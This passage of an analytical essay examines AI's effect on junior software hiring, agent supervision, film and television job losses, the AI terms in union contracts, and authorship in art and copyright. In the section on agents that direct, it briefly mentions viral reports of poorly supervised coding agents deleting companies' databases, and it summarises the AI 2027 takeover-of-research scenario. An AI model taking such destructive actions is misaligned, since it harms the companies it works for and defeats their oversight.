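Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, objects that software job adverts peaked before ChatGPT existed. Technology companies had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, interest rates then rose, and not hiring beginners costs companies the least. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, sees no evidence that AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers.

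Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not measured a causal effect. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. According to the Stanford dashboard, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and the earlier declines probably had other causes.

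However, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, told Fortune that the overhiring explanation has some truth but can't account for the size of the fall, or for similar falls among paralegals and marketing assistants.

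Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, reports research indicating that AI is not the main or only cause of unemployment among recent graduates. This need not contradict the payroll study, because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and sells insurance instead is employed but isn't counted as a young developer.

The timing fits an ordinary slump with AI as a growing additional cause. Coding agents became common only in 2025, too late to have caused what happened in 2023. But a slump alone doesn't easily explain why adverts for senior developers are now increasing while beginners fall further behind.

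### Who will direct in fifteen years?

A reader who replied to AI as Normal Technology argued that beginners learn the trade by executing, and that because agents now do the executing, in a few years there will be too few senior people to decide and deliver. A junior developer who starts in 2026 would have fifteen years' experience by 2041. If employers hire fewer juniors now, they can't later make up the shortage of developers with that much experience.

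In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) calls a related problem the supervision paradox. Agents need skilled people to oversee them, but beginners who rely on agents do not develop those skills. In the ferry example, the developer caught the double refund because she had dealt with bookings that change halfway through a process. A beginner who had only accepted code that passed its tests might not have thought to look for it.

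The payroll study found that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Language models are trained on such texts. Employment has grown faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. This may matter because, if tacit knowledge is what remains valuable, employers are cutting back on the jobs in which young workers would acquire it.

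No single company has much reason to fix this. A company that trains a beginner bears the cost, and a competitor can hire her away once she is useful. The design firms Bessen described were reluctant to train for the same reason.

One reply is that the market will correct itself. Another reader of the essay wrote that his employer had ended up with too many senior people and stopped wanting more, because it needed more people to do the work. Rising senior pay also gives people a reason to learn and employers a reason to train them. But when training takes ten years, higher pay is slow to produce more senior developers, and those who benefit from it today were hired long before anyone saw such salaries.

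Another reply is that beginners can learn to direct work without first doing all the execution themselves. Most programmers since Fortran have learned to design large systems without ever writing machine code. The comparison is imperfect because someone has to check an agent's output, unlike a compiler's. Still, beginners can learn from agents. In SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between open-source developers and their agents that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, people most often asked for help understanding existing code (19% of requests), ahead of writing new code (13%). A curious beginner could learn faster this way than by waiting for a busy colleague, though an incurious one could learn almost nothing. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, thinks the gap between good and poor engineers has never seemed so wide.

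Rao expects more people to need the quantitative training that a computer science degree gives, and disputes the idea that AI lets beginners skip it. Her conclusion is unsurprising, since her co-publisher exists to get people to study computing, but the adverts support at least her claim that employers are asking for more. A degree cannot easily provide the tacit knowledge. Apprenticeships and residencies of the kind Autor and Thompson expect could provide it, if someone pays for them.

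The last reply is that agents will direct too, so nobody will need the missing senior engineers. Anyone who relies on this has given up the argument that AI will move developers up a level.

### Software made by people who cannot program

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* (Laycock, 2026) that executives with no technical background keep telling her about apps they built over the weekend. She argues that building such an app is very different from building software for a large organisation.

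Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction. In what they call true vibe coding, the user tells the agent what to do but does not supervise it or read the code, and notices only visible faults. Most professionals instead practise "agentic engineering", in which they keep control and are responsible for the result. Supervising agents is tiring, and Simon Willison, a well-known developer, has said that he is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. There is no sharp boundary between the two practices, but Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that no company can replace its engineers with unqualified vibe coders. They add that the promoters of Fortran and later languages also promised to let everyone program, and that this never happened. That claim is too strong for Fortran, because many scientists did write their own programs in it, though they did not put professional programmers out of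 work.

A designer who replied to the essay disagreed. The designer makes small working tools all day without reading any of the code, but decides exactly what each should do, rejects bad versions and tests how the result behaves. The designer argued that if AI has taken over the syntax and left the judgement, the people who make more software will be those with judgement about the problem, who need not be engineers. Another reader answered that judgement about a problem is different from judgement about how to build the solution. Knowing all about washing clothes does not enable anyone to build a washing machine, even with a superb 3D printer, and software too needs someone who knows how to make it secure and able to cope with many users at once.

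The designer largely accepted this. The method works for small, low-stakes tools such as trackers, forms and prototypes, and fails where mistakes are invisible, as in security or in data that several people change at once. But the designer added that software hosting companies now make many of these technical choices for their customers, so untrained people can safely build a growing range of things. I think this is right, and template designers came to supply most of what the bakery needed from a web designer in the same way.

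Most of the personal software people make with coding agents takes no work from anyone, because nobody would have paid a developer to make it. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026), an experienced engineer who scorns claims that AI has mastered programming, counts personal software as one of only three cases in which nobody needs to read the code. The others are quick demonstrations of an idea and cyberattacks, where the attacker doesn't mind if something breaks.

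There is certainly more code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that, after agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages (code that programmers publish for others to reuse) reached 23% on the main site for the programming language Python and 123% on the one for Rust. According to the paper, these counts do not establish how much usable software people produced or whether agents caused the increase. Many of the people publishing packages are presumably professional developers.

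Good comparisons between untrained people and experienced developers are scarce, and SWE-chat is again the closest in this literature. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions that developers saved. Vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers had volunteered their records, and people may vibe-code mainly when they care least about the result, so part of the ninefold difference could reflect the kind of project. An experiment like Eisenmann's with the artists would give novices and engineers the same agent and the same job, then have someone try to break into what they built.

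Experienced developers seem to gain more than beginners from the same tools, at least in pay and hiring. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, finds that those who benefit tend to be senior and live in richer countries. Programmers in countries that get their work by writing code to other people's specifications are in much the same position as American programmers were after 2000.

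### Agents that direct

Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the middle layer of the sandwich, along with coding, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns it to developers rather than programmers. By the bureau's division, agents already do part of what counted as direction a few years ago. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the engineers have moved on to harder decisions. The main question is how much higher-level work remains for them to move into.

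Nobody has a good measure of how often developers leave coding agents poorly supervised. A few reports of such agents deleting companies' databases have gone viral, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people share them because such carelessness is unusual. But they also consider it one of the most critical gaps in the data that there is no way to detect a rise in poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks. Such a rise would matter even if the agents made bad decisions, because a developer who stops checking an agent's work is letting it direct the work as well as write the code.

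A senior engineer who replied to AI as Normal Technology finds that AI can write code that is convincing in each part but as a whole makes no sense or defeats its own purpose. That is a failure of design, and an agent that designs badly still needs someone to oversee it. But the engineer uses AI mostly as a kind of search engine, so this is weak evidence about how well agents can work on a whole system.

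theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, doubts that weaknesses like this will last. The author has yet to hear a reason why AI could not learn any particular thing that people do, including managing other AIs. Companies can pay experts to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. This is a plausible way to teach tasks that leave a visible trail. It is less obviously a way to teach the decision not to build something, which leaves hardly any trail, and it doesn't touch the argument about who is accountable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, denies that any milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, while granting that his whole framework might fail after a break such as AI that improves itself.

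*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes something like that break. In it, AI systems take over more and more AI research until, by the end of 2027, they are far better than people at practically everything. The group acknowledged that it could take longer. The best AI researchers are paid mainly to decide which experiments are worth running, so a machine that replaced them would be directing in the full sense.

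The scenario depends on AI making AI research faster. The sandwich, in which people decide and agents execute, would also speed up research, so a speed-up alone would not show which account is right. Evidence that agents were choosing the experiments, and choosing well, would be much more informative.

The disagreement matters most to people entering the trade. Job adverts asking for ten years' experience have grown fastest, and a graduate hired in 2027 won't have that experience until 2037. She will be scarce and well paid by then if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if the scenario is right, agents will have learned to direct the work about ten years before she does.

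## Film and television: job losses and union contracts

American film and television workers have done much worse than software developers, most of whom have kept their jobs since ChatGPT appeared. The economics writer Joseph Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in the country's creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought losses as long and as steep, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's jobs. In summer 2026 the sector employed fewer people than at any time since the 2008 recession.

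Politano suspects AI mainly because every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. AI can make songs, scripts and pictures, but it can't perform live. Wilkins (2026) reports the same Bureau of Labor Statistics figures under a more confident headline, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*. Politano says the exact share of the losses due to AI is extremely difficult to prove.

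The contrast between screen industries and live venues is weaker evidence that AI caused the job losses than it seems, because the other likely causes also affect screen industries more than live venues. People who watch more social video watch less television, but they may go to as many concerts as before. Unlike museums, studios can move their work to another country. Live venues were probably also still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, when the count begins. Wilkins notes that jobs with independent artists fell steeply even as museums and the performing arts grew.

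Publishing, which had been cutting newspaper and magazine staff for decades, lost more than 70,000 jobs. Film and publishing together account for most of the 200,000 lost jobs, leaving perhaps 30,000 in other fields. These include graphic design, where Politano sees an unusual downturn after years of calm. That downturn is easier to attribute to AI, since adverts for image work on freelance platforms also fell.

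### Before the video generators

Streaming services competed to commission new series during the years the industry calls Peak TV. Subscriptions did not cover the cost, so the services cut their budgets and produced far less, according to *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California by economists working for Otis College, a Los Angeles art school. Studio mergers eliminated more jobs. Writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, and the Los Angeles region's share of national film and television employment fell from 35% to 27% that year, according to an earlier Otis College study (2024).

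The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. OpenAI announced the public release of its text-to-video tool only in December 2024 (Los Angeles Times, 2024). At Politano's fairly steady rate of 50,000 jobs a year, more than half of the creative job losses had already happened by then. If generators had been driving the decline, it should have sped up as they improved, but Politano sees it speeding up only in recent months.

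*Creative Disruption* goes further, stating flatly that AI is not responsible for the losses in California, where film, television and sound jobs fell by 29.6% between late 2022 and 2025. It gives two main reasons. Employment grew after ChatGPT's release in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI, including writers and artists, but fell among actors and dancers, who are less exposed. The sectors in which California did worse than the rest of the country were also not the ones most exposed to AI.

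Neither argument supports such a definite conclusion. The second compares California with other states, so it can't detect film job losses that AI caused everywhere. The study's figures also seem inconsistent. It attributes 57,000 lost jobs across nine sectors to conditions specific to California, but the hardest-hit sector accounts for only 4,500 of them, so all nine could account for at most 40,500. California's high costs can't explain much of the loss in film, because the state's loss is about the same as the national one.

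The first argument depends on how one measures exposure. The indices measure whether AI can do an occupation's tasks, so a lighting technician, who carries and rigs heavy lamps, would surely score low. But a production that generates its lighting after filming doesn't need the lamps or anyone to rig them.

Studios may also be using more AI than they admit. Politano says they keep quiet because the public dislikes AI films and because their copyrights depend on people having made the work. Employees also have a motive to hide their use of AI. A video editor who feared looking expendable told the Otis researchers, "I try to keep AI use to myself". But studios seem to be getting less secretive. *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (The Citizen, 2026) describes them signing deals with AI start-ups and using the technology more and more openly.

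The Census Bureau surveys firms anonymously, which avoids some of this. It found that 43% of film and sound-recording businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 19% in the performing arts and sports. The gap matches Politano's contrast, but the question covers any use of AI, and several production companies told Otis College that they used it mostly for email, billing and dealing with vendors.

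AI could also reduce work for film crews even if no studio uses it. Politano points out that films and television are losing viewers to videos that ordinary users make, increasingly with AI. He compares this with music after Napster, the file-sharing site that undermined album sales around 2000. Recorded music became so cheap that musicians came to rely on concerts for a growing share of their income. Actors could in principle make up lost income by performing live, but film editors could not.

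AI was therefore probably a minor cause of film job losses up to 2025. Its effect may be growing now, but nobody has separated it from those of the other causes.

### A thriller shot in a grey room

The best account of which jobs AI replaces on a real film is TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, which describes a March 2026 visit to the set of the thriller *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*. The producers had turned a former car showroom in London into a room lined with grey screens. Liman, who directed *The Bourne Identity*, shot the whole film there in 20 days, with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot in real costumes under flat overhead light. AI would add the locations and lighting afterwards.

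The production had no traditional lighting system and hardly any lighting department. The construction crew built stairs and platforms for the actors to move on, but no finished sets. Wardrobe, props, hair and make-up worked as usual. The production designer, Oliver Scholl, and his team made drawings and 3D models, then fed their own images to the AI. Scholl said this gave much more specific results than a text prompt would. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, lit each scene inside the program.

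Scholl and Braham still decided what a place should look like and where the light should fall, so they are good examples of creative workers moving up a level. But the cinematographer directed software instead of the crew of electricians who normally hang and move the lamps.

The film employed 107 cast members, 100 crew for the shoot and 54 others, and the producers planned to use 55 "AI artists" during 30 weeks of post-production. If all 55 work throughout, they will put in 1,650 worker-weeks, compared with about 400 for 100 people on a 20-day shoot. Most of the labour has therefore moved from the set to desks. TheWrap does not report where the AI artists came from. Some may be former visual effects artists, but an electrician would need a lot of retraining to become an AI artist.

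Whether anybody lost work depends on what the producers would have done otherwise. Producer Ryan Kavanaugh said that filming in the story's 200 or so locations would have cost over $300 million, which he called "obviously unproducible". If so, no crew lost work on that version, because it would not have been made. The more realistic alternative was a $70 million film with fewer locations, which would have needed electricians and carpenters. Kavanaugh and his partners have founded a company to sell this way of working, so they have reason to choose the more flattering comparison.

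They hope that cheaper films will mean more films, and their company has ten more planned. But if the price of a film of this kind falls from $300 million to $70 million, studios would have to make more than four times as many just to spend the same amount, and audiences would need to find the time to watch them.

The film also shows why the causes of job losses are hard to separate. An American director and largely American producers shot it in London. A Los Angeles electrician who might once have worked on it could correctly blame either AI or the move abroad.

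### Wires, logs and assistant editors

Film-makers usually use AI for smaller jobs than generating whole scenes. Netflix paid $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, which makes post-production tools that can learn from a film's own footage. Tools that generate whole scenes have had more setbacks. TheWrap reports that OpenAI shut down its Sora video app in 2026, when Disney was about to use it, and that the video company Runway had problems at the studio Lionsgate.

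The Otis researchers interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, visual effects, animation and software. AI did well at tasks with a checkable result, such as removing wires from a stunt, logging footage, and rotoscoping (tracing a moving figure so that an editor can put it on another background). It did badly when a shot had to match a director's specific idea. The owner of a visual effects company described an unnamed, high-profile television production where 15 artists sat at workstations "fixing the AI", and said that their pay wiped out the savings.

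The study concludes that AI replaces tasks, not workers, and no interviewee said it had replaced an entire role. Yet one video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and had heard about great tools to use instead. Logging footage is a large part of an assistant editor's job, and assistants learn to edit by sitting near someone who can. If a company stops hiring assistants because a tool does the logging, it has removed a role, even if the tool does only part of the job.

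### The writers' contract of 2023

The 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended in a contract with Hollywood's first detailed rules on AI. Under the contract, AI does not count as a writer, and text it generates does not count as literary material or as source material for a script. Studios can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

These definitions matter because a screenwriter who adapts or rewrites another author's script usually gets less money and may have to share the credit. If a studio generates a script and hires a writer to fix it, the studio has to tell her where the script came from and can't use it to reduce her fee or credit. Illustrators have no such protection when clients send them a generated picture to redraw, often for a lower fee.

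The contract left open whether studios may train AI on scripts they own. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the union kept the right to challenge the practice.

The 2026 agreement keeps all of this and adds little. According to the WGA's summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment, but the company doesn't have to pay anything. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the summary "fairly light" on AI. The agreement lasts until May 2030, a year longer than usual.

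The directors' 2026 agreement also reinforces their creative authority over AI-generated footage and sets up training in AI at the employers' expense, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. These terms protect the work of directing, but only for people who are already directors.

### Replicas and synthetic actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had to deal with both digital replicas and "synthetics." A digital replica copies a real actor's face, body or voice, while a synthetic is an invented person who looks real, such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who became notorious in Hollywood. The 2023 contract already required consent for many uses of replicas and required producers to notify the union before using a synthetic.

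The 2026 agreement closes several gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios can now build a replica of an actor from ordinary film footage, and the agreement makes clear that it has the same protections as one made from a scan. If an actor supplies an existing replica, the producer must pay at least the day rate to use it. Studios previously did not need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, but they will for films that begin shooting from July 2027.

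SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax" on synthetic performers. A producer would have paid into a union fund whatever a human actor would have earned, so replacing the actor would have saved no wages. The studios refused, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Instead they promised not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Producers must also show this value compared with a replica of a real actor. They must bargain with the union first and may face arbitration.

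Nobody has defined "significant additional value". If a studio wants a generated bank teller because she is cheaper, the union will say that saving money does not add value to the film, and an arbitrator may have to decide. The damages can exceed the actor's pay. But if the actor would have cost $10,000 and the studio sees a 30% chance of losing and paying $30,000, the expected penalty is $9,000, slightly less than the tax would have been. The studio also has to allow about a month for the process. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios. That is plausible until the first few rulings establish what studios are allowed to do.

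Voice actors in television animation have similar terms. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024), producers must notify the union and bargain with it when they use a synthetic voice in place of an actor, and they need an actor's consent to use that actor's name in a prompt to generate such a voice.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2026 agreement with 91.42% of the vote, but only 19.25% of members voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18% of the membership therefore voted for it.

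### The animators

Animators won much weaker protections against AI than screenwriters did. The Animation Guild's three-year contract of 2024 provides for notice and consultation about AI (Los Angeles Times, *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns*, 2024). But under the text published by the guild (Animation Guild, 2026), producers may use new technologies even for "creative elements" and may require employees to use any AI system or its output. So a studio can require an animator to start from a generated picture, though it can't require a screenwriter to start a script in a chatbot.

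Three members of the Animation Guild's negotiating committee opposed its new contract. According to *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract*, animators can't opt out of using AI or keep their work from training it. The union's board replied that contracts alone could not solve the problem and that larger unions with more leverage had not solved it either. Members ratified the contract with 76.1% voting in favour, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*.

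A study the union had helped commission that year estimated that AI could eliminate 62,000 entertainment jobs within three years. Job totals alone can't show whether the forecast was right, because the streaming services would have cut back even without AI.

### The Oscars

Awards rules, like the writers' and actors' contracts, protect human authorship and performers' consent. In 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, said that AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and that its branches would consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) is firmer, limiting the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requiring screenplays to be human-authored. The Academy may also ask how a film used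 AI. According to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026), the Academy told NPR that its rules had always changed with technologies such as sound and colour.

The Academy announced no such condition for cinematography, production design or visual effects. A film made like *Killing Satoshi*, with real performances and a human screenwriter, could compete for the acting and writing awards even if it employed no electricians.

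### How many people

The contracts set rules on who gets credit, whose consent a studio needs and the minimum it can pay. They have few rules on how many people it hires, and those mostly cover writers.

| Agreement | What its AI terms protect | Minimum numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 and 2026 | Credit and fees when a studio supplies generated text | Two writers during production, besides the head writer, on some series |
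| Actors, 2026 | Consent and pay for replicas, bargaining over synthetics | None in the new AI terms |
| Animators, 2024 | Notice and consultation | Three writers on an animated television series, with exceptions, but none for animators |

The minimum staffing rule for writers may protect more jobs than the AI rules do. Even if a chatbot lets one writer do the work of three, a studio covered by the staffing rule still has to employ two during production. The 2026 agreement extends this requirement to more series on pay television and streaming services from 2027.

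These rules apply to each series separately. If studios make 100 series with two writers in production on each, they employ 200 writers. If they make only 60, they can employ 120 without breaking the contract. Three years after the WGA won the strictest AI rules in Hollywood, its health fund ran short of money, and the union's own summary lists the shrinking number of jobs as one reason.

The writers' and actors' rules help electricians, carpenters and assistant editors only because a film with human actors needs a larger crew than one without. *Killing Satoshi*, for example, used human actors and needed someone to build the stairs, but no one to light them.

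## Who counts as the artist: delegated work in art and copyright law

Doug Liman did not light *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* or paint its backgrounds himself, but the film will be released under his name. Artists took credit for work they directed and others carried out long before cinema. The argument that AI will move creative workers up a level depends on extending this custom to people who direct a model, because whoever counts as the author is usually paid more and often owns the result.

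### Rubens, LeWitt and the film director

In the early seventeenth century, Peter Paul Rubens ran a workshop in Antwerp that produced far more pictures than one man could paint. Otto Sperling, a Danish doctor who visited in 1621, described a large room of young painters working on pictures that Rubens had sketched in chalk. Rubens added the final touches, and the pictures sold as his.

Buyers knew about this and paid accordingly. In 1618 Rubens offered some paintings to Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador in The Hague, in exchange for antique sculptures, and his letter stated who had done what. He had painted a *Prometheus*, priced at 500 florins, except for the eagle, which was by the animal specialist Frans Snyders. A *Susanna* at 300 florins was a pupil's work that he had retouched all over. When Carleton wanted only originals, Rubens protested that one could hardly tell the retouched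 pictures from originals, though he admitted charging much less for them. Both kinds counted as his because he had invented the composition, corrected the result and staked his reputation on it. The pupils got little credit but were learning the trade. Anthony van Dyck was one of Rubens's assistants in those years.

The American artist Sol LeWitt delegated more. From 1968 he made wall drawings by writing instructions that other people usually carried out. One from 1970 reads, "Vertical lines, not straight, not touching, covering the wall evenly." It is six words shorter than the lighthouse prompt and leaves the shape of every line to whoever draws it. LeWitt wrote in 1967 that in conceptual art the artist decides everything beforehand and "the execution is a perfunctory affair", but by 1971 he was calling the people who drew his walls collaborators. The drawings are now authenticated by certificate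 instead of signature. In 2012 a collector sued a Chicago gallery for losing his certificate, because he could not sell the drawing as a LeWitt without it.

In the 1950s François Truffaut and other critics at the French magazine *Cahiers du cinéma* argued that directors could be the authors of their films, pointing out that some directors' films had a recognisable style even when the writers, crews and studios changed. Pauline Kael replied in 1971 that *Citizen Kane* owed much to its co-writer, Herman Mankiewicz, though later scholars found that she had understated Orson Welles's share of the script. Legal authorship depends on the country. In the United States the studio is usually a film's legal author, because it hires the people who make it, and union rules decide the writing credits. European Union countries must count the principal director as an author.

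Truffaut's method could also test whether people who prompt are authors. Someone whose pictures stayed recognisable as theirs across several models would have a good claim to be their author. Eisenmann's experiment measured how well artists and laypeople could copy a picture or depart from it, which is a different question, and the artists' lead was small.

### Collingwood on planning and making

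All three examples assume that someone can separate the deciding from the doing. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought craft requires this separation but art does not. In *The Principles of Art* (1938) he argued that a craftsman knows what he is going to make before he makes it. A joiner works out the dimensions of a table before cutting the wood, so a second joiner could do the cutting. But a sculptor playing with clay may find a little dancing man taking shape under his fingers without having planned one, and the result can still be a work of art. Collingwood accepted that art can also be planned, as most architecture is.

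He reasoned that artists express emotions and do not know exactly what they feel until they have expressed it. A painter sees something in a subject before starting, but sees far more while painting. He therefore regarded the painter's constant checking of the picture as part of making it, not as a later review.

If Collingwood is right, artists get some of their ideas by making the work, which is a problem for the moving-up argument in art but not in accounting. The argument assumes that an illustrator can still direct the work when a machine takes over the drawing. But suppose she is drawing the lighthouse keeper's hand, notices that it grips the letter too tightly, and decides that the news is bad. She had no opinion about the news until she drew the hand, and if she gives up drawing, she loses the occasions for such ideas. The designer who wrote to an advice column said she had been getting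 slower at having ideas since AI began starting her work, which is roughly what Collingwood would predict.

But she might notice a tight grip in the twelfth picture a model returns and build the scene around it. Collingwood's theory allows this, because he was defending discovery, not manual labour. He even thought a tune could be complete in the composer's head before anyone wrote it down, so he need not have objected to LeWitt's use of draughtsmen. He would want to know whether the illustrator is still finding things out as the picture develops, or only approving pictures.

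He also excluded a great deal from art proper, including work meant to produce a reaction decided in advance. That covers advertisements and probably most of what designers and illustrators do for a living. A ferry company that commissions an illustration to sell tickets is buying craft in his sense. His argument is therefore strongest for picture books and personal work, and weakest for the commissions that provide most illustrators' income.

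### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in August 2024. He generalised that art is "something that results from making a lot of choices". By his rough estimate, writing a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, while someone who asks a model for the story in a 100-word prompt makes about 100 and leaves the rest to the model. Chiang thought the model would make those choices by averaging what other writers had chosen, which is bland, or by imitating a particular writer.

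Chiang rejected the idea that the 100 choices are the important ones. He thought the small choices made along the way matter as much as the few large ones at the start, and that the artistry lies in how all these choices fit together. The moving-up argument depends on the opposite view, that the valuable part of the work is concentrated in direction.

His count of one choice per word is crude. Few writers agonise over the two words after "once upon", and "make it rhyme" is three words that change every line of a poem. LeWitt's ten words would count as only ten choices. But he is right that a short prompt leaves most of a picture undecided, as in the lighthouse keeper example.

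Chiang considered people who spend a long time on their prompts, such as the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 pictures with DALL-E 2 to get 20 for a gallery exhibition. Chiang accepted that someone with very fine control over a generator could deserve to be called an artist. He doubted that AI companies wanted such customers, because the attraction of their products is that people get out much more than they put in. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but companies have since added tools for editing one part of a picture at a time.

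Defenders of prompting also argue that selecting an image can be an artistic act. Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition in 1917, and most art historians accept that choosing it was the art. But Duchamp's choice was startling, and people choosing among four similar generated pictures usually take the one they think looks best.

Both sides of the debate compare generative AI to photography. In *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age*, the psychologist Oppenheimer recalls that the painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared painting dead on seeing an early photograph in 1839. Painting survived and became stranger, and photography became an art. Oppenheimer expects prompting to become an art too, and likens it to improvised jazz. He adds that artists have always had collaborators, such as novelists' editors. The comparison with editors gives his argument little support, because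 editors are not considered the authors of the novels they edit, and a person who asks for a text, reads it and sends it back with comments is doing something very like an editor's job. Oppenheimer admits that AI wrote parts of his essay and that he could no longer easily say which.

Chiang's account of photography is more useful. He suspected that it did not look like an art at first because people saw few choices in it, and that this changed as photographers discovered how much they could control. The same thing happened with drum machines. Prospect describes how the producer J Dilla tapped beats into one, then shifted individual sounds slightly to make rhythms he could not have played by hand. Anyone could get a standard beat from the same machine by pressing a button. If generators develop like this, people who learn to make thousands of small choices with them will be artists by Chiang's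 test, while most users will still accept standard output.

Delaroche was also partly right. Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that the real victims of photography were the painters of portrait miniatures, most of whom soon became photographers. They kept their customers by switching to the camera, but few of the illustrators on Pixiv have switched to generative AI.

### One brief, sent twice

Suppose an assistant at a publishing house emails the line about the lighthouse keeper to an illustrator and pastes the same line into an image model, and both return a picture. Nobody would call her the artist of the illustrator's picture, because she is a client who had an idea and asked for a picture of it. She did the same thing with the model, so it is hard to see how she could be the artist of that picture either. The only difference is that there is nobody else to credit for the model's picture,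 and that does not make her its artist.

LeWitt also sent out a one-line instruction, but people value his wall drawing for what that instruction settles, and any set of crooked lines that do not touch would satisfy it. People would value the picture of the keeper for his face, the light and the way he holds the letter, all of which the assistant left open. Credit seems to go to whoever made the decisions that people value a work for, which also explains why Rubens's pupils went unnamed while Snyders, who painted the eagle, was named.

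Now suppose that the assistant asks for 600 revisions. If she only writes "no, try again" each time, she is still just a client. If she gives specific instructions, such as "make him older" or "turn him away from the window", and the illustrator follows each one, then she has designed the picture, and the illustrator might agree.

With a model, the answer depends on whether each revision keeps the choices made in earlier ones. The lighthouse prompt leaves ten choices open, with four options each. Suppose the assistant knows which option she wants for each choice, and the model shows her four pictures per round.

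- If every round starts again from nothing, only about one picture in a million has all ten choices right, and she needs about 262,000 rounds on average.
- If she can lock each choice once it is right and go on to the next, she needs about 15 rounds.

After 624 rounds of the first kind, she would have seen 2,496 pictures, with a 91% chance that at least one got a particular five choices right and a 46% chance for six. She would probably have to accept what the model produced for the other four or five. People who revise prompts fall between the two cases, because they can repeat "older" in the next prompt but the model may not follow it. A sender who works in the second way has a strong claim to have made the picture, whereas working in the first way mainly takes patience.

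American courts have drawn a similar line in cases where both parties were human. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against an artist who wants copyright in an AI-generated picture, cites several. One court held that a woman who told programmers what their software should do was not an author of it. Another held that a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the final drawings was not an author of them. But a man who assembled a series of maps and directed a printer in specific detail could be the author of the combined map, because the printer only had to transcribe it.

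### From Oscar Wilde to a cat in a robe

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court first had to decide whether someone who uses a machine can be an author. A printing firm had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph was a mechanical record with no author. The Court ruled for Sarony, finding that the picture came from his own conception because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression.

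The legal scholar Christine Haight Farley has written that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The government correctly replies that this played no part in the Court's reasoning. Still, if Farley is right, the Court in the founding case on photography recognized a man who directed others as the author.

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects generated output only where a person has determined enough of what it expresses, and that prompts alone are not enough (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). People can hold copyright in their own work that remains visible in the output, in a creative arrangement of generated material, or in their changes to it. Using AI as an aid does not affect copyright in the rest of a work, so a film with generated special effects still qualifies even if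 nobody owns the effects (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI*, 2025).

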